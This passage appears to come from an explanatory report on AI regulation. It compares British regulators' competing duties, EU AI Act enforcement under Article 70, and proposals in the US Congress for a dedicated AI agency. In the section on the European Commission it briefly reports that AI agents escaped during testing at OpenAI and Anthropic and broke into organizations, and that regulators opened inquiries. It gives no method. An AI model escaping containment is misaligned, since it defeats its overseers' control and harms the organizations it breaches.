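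Competing duties were only one cause of the FSA's mistakes. International capital rules were much too weak. By a later, stricter definition, RBS had capital of about 2 percent of its risk-weighted assets at the end of 2007, while the standard adopted after the crisis would have required at least 9.5 percent. Politicians also pushed for light regulation. The law required the FSA to consider the international competitiveness of British finance, and in 2005 the chancellor, Gordon Brown, promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch". When Prime Minister Tony Blair complained that year about heavy-handed supervision, the FSA's chairman reassured him that only six people supervised HSBC, one of the world's largest banks. The FSA thought its leaders would almost certainly have faced complaints that they were harming London if they had proposed tougher supervision before 2007.

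The next government blamed the regulator's structure. In *A new approach to financial regulation*, HM Treasury objected to a "single, monolithic financial regulator" that dealt with everything from global investment banks to the smallest financial adviser. In *Speech by the Financial Secretary to the Treasury, Mark Hoban MP*, Hoban asked how one body could pursue "multiple conflicting objectives". In 2013 the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, took over supervising the soundness of banks and insurers, and the new Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took over supervising conduct.

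The FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, predicted that the split would keep supervisors' attention on soundness even when most people thought banks were safe. That is plausible and consistent with Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to group tasks by how easily an employer can measure them, but it's hard to test. Capital requirements rose sharply in the same years, and the regulators hired more and better supervisors, so British banks would probably have become safer even without the split.

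### Britain's AI principles

Britain faced the question of competing duties again when it decided how to regulate AI. In a March 2023 white paper, the government proposed no new AI regulator and instead asked existing ones to apply five principles within their remits: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The principles were not law, so regulators had to fit them into the powers they already had.

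In February 2024 the government offered regulators a shared £10 million to build AI expertise. The FCA alone planned to raise about £780 million in fees for 2025–26, so the £10 million equalled less than five days of its fee income. Regulators therefore had to fund almost all AI work from existing budgets.

| Regulator | Staff in 2025 (approximate) | Law it applies to AI | Example of its AI work |
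|---|---|---|---|
| FCA | 5,000 | Financial conduct rules | Since 2025, helping firms test AI services in real markets |
| Ofcom, the communications regulator | 1,500 | Online Safety Act 2023 | In January 2026, opening an investigation of X over sexualized images made with its chatbot, Grok |
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | 1,000 | Data protection law | In 2023, provisionally finding that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks of its chatbot |

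In the Ofcom and ICO examples, AI work and the older duty are almost the same. Ofcom has to protect people from illegal images whether a person or a program made them. The ICO closed the Snap case in 2024 after the company produced a more thorough risk assessment, which the ICO would have expected for any risky use of personal data. The British approach asks regulators to handle AI within their existing remits, so the new work tends to support their older duties. That is the strongest argument for the approach, but regulators may overlook AI problems that don't resemble anything they already handle.

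The ICO receives about 40,000 data protection complaints a year, or about 40 for every member of staff. Each complainant expects an answer, and delays show up in the ICO's published figures. Nobody complains about a risk that the ICO has not yet noticed. The ICO's position is therefore close to the numerical example above, and under the model, work on new kinds of AI risk will be short of staff whenever complaints rise.

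### The duty to promote growth

The Deregulation Act 2015 also requires many British regulators to consider the desirability of promoting economic growth. The ICO has had this duty since 2017, and the government extended it to Ofcom in 2024. Financial regulators have a separate duty. Parliament dropped the FSA's competitiveness requirement when it split the agency, but in 2023 it gave the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority a secondary objective to support growth and international competitiveness.

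These duties seem mild. A regulator that considers growth and decides to act anyway has obeyed the 2015 law, and the duties give it a good reason to avoid pointless rules. The risk comes from how ministers judge regulators. Ministers cannot see how much one regulator adds to national growth, but they do hear companies complain about slow approvals and unwelcome investigations. A regulator that wants to please ministers can reduce those complaints by acting less often.

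In December 2024, UK Prime Minister Keir Starmer and his colleagues asked regulators for ideas to support growth. On January 21, 2025, the government replaced Marcus Bokkerink, chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), with an interim chair, Doug Gurr, who had once run Amazon's UK business. Ministers did not accuse Bokkerink of misconduct. Chancellor Rachel Reeves said the government wanted someone who shared its strategic direction.

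The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had spent two years examining whether large technology companies were gaining too much control over AI through partnerships with its developers. In March 2025 it ended its inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, after concluding that merger law didn't cover it. The removal of the CMA's chair, Bokkerink, may have had nothing to do with this, because the CMA had already cleared Amazon's investment in Anthropic in September 2024, while he was in charge. His removal could affect other regulators more than any one case, because they had just seen a chair lose his job over growth, and no minister had removed anyone for being too slow on AI risks.

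The situation is uncomfortably similar to 2005, when an agency had to consider competitiveness, ministers wanted a lighter touch, and experts thought the main danger was under control. The present law is better designed because it ranks growth below the financial regulators' main objectives. But Carrigan's account of the MMS suggests that staff respond to what politicians currently want as well as to how a statute ranks its goals.

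### The argument over AI in finance

According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026), the committee opened an inquiry in February 2025 into whether financial regulators were doing enough about AI. It received 84 written submissions, as well as letters from six large AI and cloud companies. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 75 percent of financial firms said they already used AI.

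In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on January 20, the committee accused the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury of a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed the public and the financial system to harm. It wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks that automated systems might set off. It also wanted the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how well senior managers must understand the systems they oversee, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). The committee complained that the authorities had not used their new powers over AI and cloud suppliers.

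The FCA argued in its defense that existing rules already covered AI. It had said in 2025 that it planned no extra rules for AI. David Geale, one of its executive directors, told the committee that individuals at financial firms were "on the hook" for harm that AI caused to consumers. The Stack's *Is regulatory opacity chilling AI adoption in financial services?* contrasts this with the industry's complaint that unclear rules were discouraging firms from adopting advanced AI.

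Geale's answer is reasonable as law, since a bank that treats a borrower unfairly is responsible whether it used a person or a program. It is less helpful to a manager who has to decide how much testing is enough. The industry's complaint also suggests that regulators don't have to choose between growth and protection here. Waiting to issue clear guidance serves neither duty, because such guidance would help firms adopt AI and help customers get redress.

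According to the committee's inquiry page, *AI in financial services*, the Bank replied in a letter dated March 16, and the committee published further replies on April 16. The Bank said it was testing the risks AI posed to the financial system.

After Anthropic announced its Mythos model, the authorities moved much faster on cyber risk than they had on the committee's other concerns. Supervisors were already working on cyber risk, and AI attacks added to that work. Using the powers over suppliers required a decision outside any existing routine, and in July the Treasury had still not named the first companies.

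The committee's deadline for the FCA's guidance is the end of December 2026. The committee can easily check whether the FCA has published it, but it is harder to see from outside whether the FCA then has enough staff to find out how banks' AI systems treat their customers.

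## Who holds regulators to account when AI duties are spread among them?

Britain's Treasury Committee could criticize the main authorities responsible for AI in finance in a single report because there were only three. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, spreads enforcement among many more. Each of the 27 member states appoints its own enforcers, often several, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rest of the Act. A company can challenge a decision in court, but a person harmed by an AI system that no authority has examined has far less power to hold any of them to account.

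### How the AI Act divides enforcement

The Act bans a few practices and sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, lending and policing, and AI that controls the safety of products. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and are used in products such as ChatGPT.

Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products against EU rules, enforce the EU AI Act for most AI systems. They already checked toys and machinery, and the Act extends their work to software. *Article 74*, in the European Commission's online edition of the law, sets out who checks what, and other articles give some of the work to the Commission.

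| What needs checking | Who enforces the rules |
|---|---|
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | The authority that already checks the product |
| High-risk AI that banks and insurers use in their financial services | The national financial supervisor |
| High-risk AI for policing, border control, courts and elections | The data protection authority, or a body with equal independence |
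| Other high-risk AI, such as hiring tools | Whichever authority the country chooses |
| General-purpose models | The Commission, through its AI Office |
| AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in the largest online platforms | The AI Office, with some exceptions |

A country may depart from the first two rows if it makes sure the authorities coordinate. Bank supervisors in the euro area should also tell the European Central Bank anything they learn about AI that might matter to its own supervision.

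The last row comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law from July. It gives the AI Office sole authority over the developers of those systems. Businesses that only use them still answer to national authorities.

### What Article 70 requires

The European Commission's *Article 70* requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Governments must also give them enough money and enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. But the article does not mention who appoints an authority's head, whether a minister may give it orders, or when a government may dismiss its officials.

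The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is much stricter. It requires "complete independence", forbids officials to take instructions from anyone, and lets governments dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer qualify for the job. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection commissioner's term early. Of the three attributes that Paul Tucker looks for in an independent agency, the GDPR directly protects one, job security, while Article 70 guarantees none in detail.

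The looser wording suits product inspectors, who often work inside ministries, but it works less well when the product belongs to the government. The Act partly addresses this by requiring whoever checks AI used by police, border guards and courts to be as independent as a data protection authority. It does not require the same for software that decides who gets welfare benefits, which is also high-risk, so one minister's staff could end up checking another minister's system.

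### Four national choices

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks how countries carry out the Act, describes very different arrangements.

| Country | Lead authority | Relation to the government | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | The prime minister appoints its head and can dismiss them | Law in force since October 2025 |
| Netherlands | Data protection authority and digital infrastructure inspectorate, coordinating ten authorities | The first is independent by EU law; the second belongs to a ministry | Draft law of April 2026 |
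| Germany | Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates energy, telecoms, post and railways | A federal agency under a ministry, with more independence in some duties than others | Law in force since July 2026 |
| Hungary | Minister for Enterprise Development | Part of the government | Decree of 2025 |

Italy was the first member state to pass a national law for the Act. Its data protection authority had asked to enforce the Act in 2024, the year after it made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT in Italy for about a month. Parliament instead chose the cybersecurity agency, and had the Agency for Digital Italy approve the bodies that certify AI products. Financial supervisors remain responsible for AI in finance, and the data protection authority keeps its older powers. Chief Justice John Roberts's argument in *Slaughter* fits Italy well, since voters who dislike how the cybersecurity agency enforces the Act know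 which politician to blame, but it is weak when the system under investigation is the government's own.

Under the Dutch plan, by contrast, the data protection authority would share the coordinating role with the inspectorate, and the financial markets regulator and the central bank would be among the ten enforcers. A minister could not easily silence all of them, but a member of parliament with a complaint might have to work out which of the ten to question.

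Germany's government approved a draft law in February, and ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) reported in June that it had passed. Schäfer writes in *Bundesnetzagentur* that the law took effect on July 29 and that the agency must promote AI innovation as well as police AI. Promotion will probably be the easier duty to measure.

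The Bundesnetzagentur's history shows that an agency can be independent in one duty and not in another. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that German law gave it less independence in energy regulation than EU energy law requires. That ruling does not automatically apply to its AI work, which falls under Article 70 of the AI Act. For AI systems used by police, border authorities and courts, the government's draft law created a special chamber, inside the agency, that takes no instructions.

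Hungary's choice of a minister is the hardest to reconcile with Article 70. A minister can try to be impartial about a company's chatbot, but is unlikely to appear independent when the government has invested in the company or uses its product. If the Commission thinks a country has broken the rules, it can bring infringement proceedings, which may end at the Court of Justice.

### The case for data protection authorities

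In a July 2024 statement, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, called for its members to have a much larger role under the AI Act. It recommended that governments make them the market surveillance authorities for high-risk AI systems used in policing, border control and the courts, and consider them for the other high-risk uses. It also wanted them to be each country's single point of contact, the office that deals with the public and other authorities about the Act.

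The Board argued that its members are already independent and have experience with AI. Much high-risk AI also processes personal data, so one authority could examine a system under both laws and spare companies contradictory decisions. A Dutch case supports the point about experience. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory handling of childcare benefit applicants' nationality data. An authority under a minister is least convincing in such a case, where a government has used data against its own citizens.

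There are good arguments on the other side:

- The Act is largely a product safety law. Specialists in privacy may know little about testing a medical device or a machine.
- Data protection authorities are already busy with complaints, and the Board itself said that its members would need more money and staff.
- Their main goal can conflict with the Act's. To find out whether a hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic group, its developer may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which privacy law protects especially strongly. The July amendments allow more companies to use such data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. An authority created to protect personal data may read those conditions narrowly.
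- An authority that no politician can direct is also harder for voters to influence, which matters when it decides how strictly to regulate an industry.

The last two objections are weaker for police and border systems, where the authority mainly has to restrain the state, than for AI in industry, where it has to balance safety against cost.

Most governments have rejected the Board's broader advice. In the Future of Life Institute's June table, ten of the 27 governments had chosen, proposed or expected to choose a communications or network regulator as the lead authority or contact point. Only Luxembourg proposed to give its data protection authority the lead role alone. Denmark and Malta made their data protection authorities one enforcer among several. This pattern does not prove that governments were avoiding independent supervision. Ministries may find these other regulators easier to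 work with, but communications regulators also have engineers and experience with large technology companies.

Brazil's Senate came closer to the Board's position. In December 2024 it passed a bill that would make the data protection authority, the ANPD, the coordinator of a national system of AI oversight. Regulators in sectors such as banking and health would supervise AI there, while the ANPD would issue general rules and cover areas that have no regulator. To become law, the bill also needs the approval of the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee began to examine it in 2025.

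The ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, began work in 2020 as part of the president's office. In September 2025 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva turned it into a regulatory agency by provisional measure, and the government put it in charge of a new law protecting children online. So Brazil's plan would have AI regulation coordinated by an authority that is still building its independence and has just taken on another large duty. The authority would also need a way to settle disagreements with older regulators, such as the central bank, that have more staff and political influence.

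### Missed deadlines and thin staffing

EU countries had until August 2, 2025 to appoint their authorities under the AI Act. Ireland named about 15 that September and described itself as one of the few countries ready to enforce the rules, according to Euronews (2025). In March 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the European Commission's public list included only eight of 27 contact points. Three of the eight were still provisional in an April copy of the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

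The list was also a poor guide for anyone with a complaint, because it showed no contact point for Denmark or Finland, although both had appointed one by law. By June 17, according to the Future of Life Institute, nine countries had appointed both kinds of authority that the Act requires, twelve had done so partly or proposed to, and six had appointed none. Germany has since appointed both. Cullen International's *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026) counted only four national AI laws in force among 21 countries in June, because some governments had made their appointments by decree.

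Most duties for high-risk AI were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the July amendments moved them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending law attributes the delay mainly to the lack of technical standards and the late appointment of national authorities. National governments had missed the deadline for appointing those authorities, and then, in the Council, which passes EU laws with the European Parliament, they voted for more time partly for that reason. The Commission could have brought infringement proceedings, but those take years and would not have produced trained inspectors by August.

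The bans on the worst practices have applied since February 2025, and a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent has applied since December 2, 2026. A country without an authority can't easily enforce these bans.

Even appointed authorities may lack staff. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that a German draft law provided for about 100 full-time posts at the national authority, which must also run a help desk and a "sandbox" where companies test AI under supervision. The Commission's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, against a target of 140, and only some of them enforce the Act. Independent experts who led the drafting of its code for general-purpose models wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone.

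The AI Office pays senior technical staff between $52,000 and $109,000 a year. The UK's AI Security Institute pays $126,000 to $175,000, and the European offices of leading AI companies pay $241,000 to $422,000. Article 70 requires countries to report to the Commission every two years on whether their authorities have enough resources. The Commission can use these reports to embarrass a government that underfunds its regulator, but nobody can put the same pressure on the Commission over its own staffing. The July law requires the Commission to provide adequate resources "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount depends on the yearly EU budget negotiations.

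### The Commission and the most powerful models

The Commission is responsible for the models that carry the largest risks, and Article 70 does not apply to it. National governments nominate the 27 commissioners, who are mostly career politicians, and the European Parliament approves them as a group. The commissioners also propose EU laws, negotiate trade agreements and run industrial policy. The EU treaties forbid them to take instructions from any government, but the Commission is not a specialist regulator kept apart from politics.

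There are practical reasons for having a single enforcer in Brussels. A general-purpose model reaches all 27 EU countries at once, and few of them could hire enough experts to examine it. A single enforcer also prevents companies from choosing their regulator by choosing where to put their main EU office. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has that office leads most cross-border cases. This put Ireland in charge of many American technology companies and drew complaints about delay.

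The disadvantage is that enforcement can harm the Commission's other goals. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the AI Office, is also responsible for strengthening Europe's technology industry, and some of the Office's units promote AI. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. In August 2025 President Donald Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he thought unfair to American companies. By Tucker's test, separate committees should make decisions about enforcement and about these other goals. The Commission has still acted against American companies under other laws. In December 2025, for example, it fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million.

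Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly worldwide sales. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase these fines.

The first test concerns the break-ins by escaped AI agents that the FTC is also investigating. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) described an AI Office inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic in October, and the Commission sent both companies requests for information. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials want to know whether the agents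 reached any EU-based organizations. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

The Act may not cover the incidents because it exempts research, and both companies were testing their models when the agents escaped. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Lawyers doubted in October that the Act reaches that far. If they are right, no authority in the EU can use the Act to supervise a model during testing. Data protection authorities might still act if the agents exposed Europeans' personal data, and police could investigate hacking, but neither could require a developer to test its next model more safely.

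Either decision will also attract political suspicion. American officials can call the cases an attack on American companies if the Commission opens them, and critics can blame trade pressure if it drops them, even on sound legal grounds. A specialist regulator with protected officials would face the same legal question, but it would have fewer other interests for critics to point to.

It is easier to challenge the Commission for acting than for doing nothing. A company that the Commission fines can appeal. Businesses that build on another company's general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office about the model's developer, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to a danger. Members of the public have no comparable right to complain about general-purpose models. The European Parliament can question commissioners and, by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast, dismiss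 the whole Commission, but dismissal is too drastic a response to one neglected case.

### One hiring tool, several regulators

Suppose a supermarket chain in Munich uses an AI tool to rank job applicants. A software company in Berlin sells the tool and built it on a general-purpose model from an American developer. The tool scores women below equally qualified men, and a fault exposes 5,000 applicants' CVs online.

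The chain normally has to report the leak to Bavaria's data protection authority within 72 hours. The authority can investigate, order changes and fine the chain. The software company may be at fault, but Berlin's authority supervises it, so each firm may blame the other to a different regulator. An applicant has strong rights here. She can claim compensation in court, appeal against the authority's decision, and sue the authority if it fails to deal with her complaint or update her on it within three months.

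A rejected applicant can sue the chain for discrimination under German equality law. The Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency can advise her and try to arrange a settlement, but it cannot fine anyone. Her main problem is finding out what happened, because she sees just her own rejection and the bias shows up only across thousands of applicants' scores.

The Bundesnetzagentur could fill that gap, because the AI Act lets it demand the tool's documentation and training data, and its source code if other checks prove insufficient. It could order the software company to correct the tool or take it off the market. If the company discovered that its tool had broken equality law, it would have to report a serious incident. Article 73, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, then requires the market surveillance authority to inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights. The Commission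 lists 20 such bodies in Germany. Under the July amendments, they can ask the Bundesnetzagentur for the file, and it must respond "without undue delay", but the law doesn't specify a number of days.

None of these duties applies to hiring tools until December 2, 2027, and they may never apply to this tool. The high-risk rules cover a system sold before that date only if its design changes significantly afterward or if public authorities are meant to use it. A private employer could keep using the tool unchanged for years. The GDPR and equality law would still apply, but no market surveillance authority could inspect the tool under the high-risk rules.

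The software company might find that the bias came from the American model. The Bundesnetzagentur does not supervise the model's developer, so the question passes to the Commission. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act's heavier duties for the most capable models cover "systemic" risks, and that discrimination is not among the risks that always count as systemic. The developer could blame the hiring tool, the software company could blame the model, and the chain that bought the tool could say it did so in good faith.

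If the American developer sells the hiring tool itself, the AI Office becomes the only authority that can enforce the Act against the developer, while the Bundesnetzagentur still supervises the supermarket chain. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects a violation by the developer, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office has four months to announce whether it will act or explain why not. This is a useful safeguard against requests being ignored, but the Office sends its explanation to the German authority, not to the applicant.

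| Body | What it can act on | Who can review its decision | How the case can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authorities | The leak and misuse of applicants' data | German courts, which can also deal with inaction | The chain and the software company answer to different authorities |
| Labor court | Discrimination by the chain | Higher courts | The applicant never learns that the tool marked women down |
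| Bundesnetzagentur | The tool and the chain's use of it | German courts | The tool predates the rules, or the cause lies in the model |
| European Commission | The model, and the tool if the same company made both | The Court of Justice | The Commission decides that other cases matter more |

The applicant, like anyone who suspects a violation of the AI Act, can also complain to the Bundesnetzagentur, but the Act only requires it to take complaints into account. As Gardhouse and colleagues note, the Act does not let individuals sue companies for breaking it, so people have to rely on other laws and on the authorities' willingness to act.

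Nobody is responsible for following the whole case. Bavaria's data protection authority reports to the Bavarian parliament, the German parliament can question ministers about the Bundesnetzagentur, and the Commission answers to the European Parliament. Each parliament could get an accurate account of why its own regulator did not stop the tool. A simple remedy would be to keep the first authority that receives a complaint responsible for it until another accepts it in writing, and to let the applicant see where it was sent.

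## Would a new AI agency avoid these problems?

A single AI agency could have examined both the Munich supermarket's hiring tool and the American model it ran on, so the two developers could not have blamed each other when answering to different regulators. Data protection authorities would still have handled the leaked CVs, and a court would still have decided the applicant's discrimination claim. A new agency would close some gaps between regulators, but it would give companies and complainants one more body to deal with.

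### The case for a dedicated regulator

In May 2023, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman asked a US Senate committee for a new agency to license the most powerful models. A bill in the 2023–24 US Congress proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allies including Consumer Reports wrote to Senate leaders calling for binding safety standards set by the government, but did not specify which agency should set them.

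The best argument for a new agency is that some dangers fall outside existing regulators' authority. The FTC can punish a false claim about a model but cannot decide whether the model is safe to build, and the EU's AI Act may not cover models still in testing. The United States had a similar gap in 1937, when a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. No law required the manufacturer to test it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because its name, Elixir Sulfanilamide, falsely implied that it contained alcohol. In 1938 Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, but it gave the work to the existing FDA, so the case supports new powers more than it supports a new agency.

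Supporters also hope that an agency with one goal would avoid the conflicts that hurt the Forest Service and Britain's FSA. Congress tried this with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted the industry and regulated its safety, so in 1974 Congress split it and gave safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission found that the NRC had concentrated so much on licensing new plants that it had neglected overall safety. Applicants complain when licensing is slow, but a plant that is gradually becoming unsafe attracts no complaints, so an agency with a single goal can still neglect the part of it that is hard to measure.

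Another argument for a single agency is that few people understand frontier models well. Ten agencies hiring separately will compete for them with one another and with companies that pay more. But a government can pool its experts without creating a regulator. Britain did so in the AI Security Institute, which it set up in 2023. The Bank of England now consults the institute, but it has no power to give orders.

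### The case against

The British government rejected a new AI regulator in its 2023 white paper, arguing that it would confuse businesses and conflict with the work of existing regulators. At the Senate hearing where Altman asked for a new agency, Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to build on existing US regulators.

One objection to a new agency is that it takes years to build. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and it opened a year later, which was quick because it took over staff and rules from other agencies. It issued its main mortgage rule, which required lenders to check that borrowers could repay, in January 2013. The rule took effect a year later, three and a half years after the law. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete kept doubling every four months, the pace Breeden gave for 2024, it would grow more than a thousandfold in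 that time. However, most of the delay came from writing the rule, which an older agency would also have needed time to do, and the delay from being new was closer to a year.

Defining the agency's jurisdiction is a more lasting problem. Congress created the FCC in 1934 to regulate communication by wire and radio. In 1966 the commission claimed authority over cable television, partly to protect over-the-air broadcasters. The Supreme Court accepted the claim in 1968, but Congress did not write the power into law until 1984. An agency defined by a technology has to decide what it covers whenever the technology changes, and AI is spreading into most products. The safety office in the 2023–24 bill would have overseen some computer chips and rented computing power as well as models.

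A third worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The Interstate Commerce Commission began in 1887 as a check on railroads. In 1935 Congress put it in charge of trucking, with the support of railroads that were losing freight to trucks, and for decades it restricted who could enter the business. An AI agency would deal mainly with a handful of companies, and they are already trying to shape it. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a leading developer's blueprint from June, which would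 turn several state laws into national rules, stop states from adding their own, and strengthen the federal testing center.

Companies that lobby over a law have not necessarily captured the agency it creates, and developers know things that lawmakers need to learn. The latest bills are also tougher than Anthropic's draft. Still, an existing regulator has some protection that a new one would lack, because it deals with many industries and no single AI company matters much to its budget or its officials' careers.

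Duplication seems the weakest objection. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the FTC can act against many of the same lenders. Congress told them to coordinate, and in 2012 they agreed to notify each other before opening investigations. Coordinating takes staff time, but the EU's experience suggests that cases that no authority takes up are a bigger problem than cases that two authorities want.

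### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026 Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would put a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Rep. Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
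| Who checks the models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main demand on developers | Safety plans and disclosure, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Models must meet government safety standards |
| Blocking power | The government can block dangerous models | No release without approval | The Commerce Secretary can block a release |

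Under *Slaughter*, an official who can stop a company's product exercises executive power, so the president could control the regulator by firing its head, whichever bill passed.

The FRONTIER Act began as a joint effort by Trahan and a Republican, Jay Obernolte. In the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan has since revised, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, would write the rules, license the verifiers and receive reports. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line among the definitions creates the post. That line sets no term of office. The under secretary could charge developers fees only to cover the cost of registering them, so the rest of the office's work would presumably depend on Congress's yearly budget. Of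 Tucker's three attributes of independence, the official would have some control over policy instruments, but not job security or a safe budget.

The powers in the July text vary with a developer's size:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on it at release and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also register, publish a safety plan, follow it and hire an outside auditor.
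- One with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must have a licensed verifier assess its safety at least every six months, including the models it uses only internally.

Breaking the transparency rules could cost up to $1 million a day. The fine for operating without registering is only $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is about 1 percent of what the smallest company required to register spends on AI. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the July version also included an emergency authority, but describes the bill as mainly about visibility.

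The under secretary could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. This is an unusually firm limit on mission creep, because officials could not extend their authority to smaller developers. But if better methods made a smaller model equally dangerous, Congress would have to change the law before the agency could act.

The July text leaves the hardest decision to the verifiers. Under its standard, a developer's precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people, and would save 100 lives by speeding up medical research. The expected death toll is one, so the model passes easily. Many people would reject this model because they care more about avoiding a disaster than about the average outcome. Under Tucker's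 conditions, elected politicians should make such a choice, but the July text would have private verifiers make it under rules written by an appointed official.

Accountability to Congress is also weak. The under secretary would send lawmakers a yearly report with the incidents anonymized and combined, so a committee could not tell whether the agency had been lenient with one company. State attorneys general could see more, because they could choose to receive the incident reports themselves. They could also sue developers that broke the transparency rules, which would provide a check on an agency the president controls.

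Schiff's MONITOR Act relies on licensing. He had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) for independent monitors inside AI companies, and his bill would also require approval before a company released an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this requirement would formalize what the Trump administration already does. An understaffed agency that must act to block a model may miss a dangerous one. Under licensing, it would hold up safe models too, and companies and politicians would press it to hurry, as they did the NRC. A president who controls the agency could also delay a disfavored company without giving a reason.

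The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Its sponsors released an outline on November 19, and Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models even before internal use. There is a precedent at nuclear plants, where the NRC has kept resident inspectors since the late 1970s. It moves each one after at most seven years so that they do not grow too close to the operator. Under the draft, developers would also be liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

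The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Department's testing center limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. That decision would create unusually big winners and losers. Congress can legitimately make it, but if Congress only authorizes limits and lets officials set their level, it delegates the kind of choice that Tucker would leave to politicians.

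The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors would probably have to reintroduce all three proposals in the next Congress. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in spring 2027, most of it would take effect in autumn 2028.

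Another bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would not create a new regulator. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). An existing department could take on this power sooner than a new agency could, though it would still need staff who can judge whether a model is dangerous.

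### A tester without the power to punish

A third option separates testing from enforcement. A technical body examines models, and existing regulators decide what to do about its findings in their own fields. If testers found that a model could break into a common type of payment software, bank supervisors could tell banks to fix the software. This arrangement gives regulators knowledge they lack but no new authority over the developer, so it doesn't close the gap that supporters of a new agency complain about.

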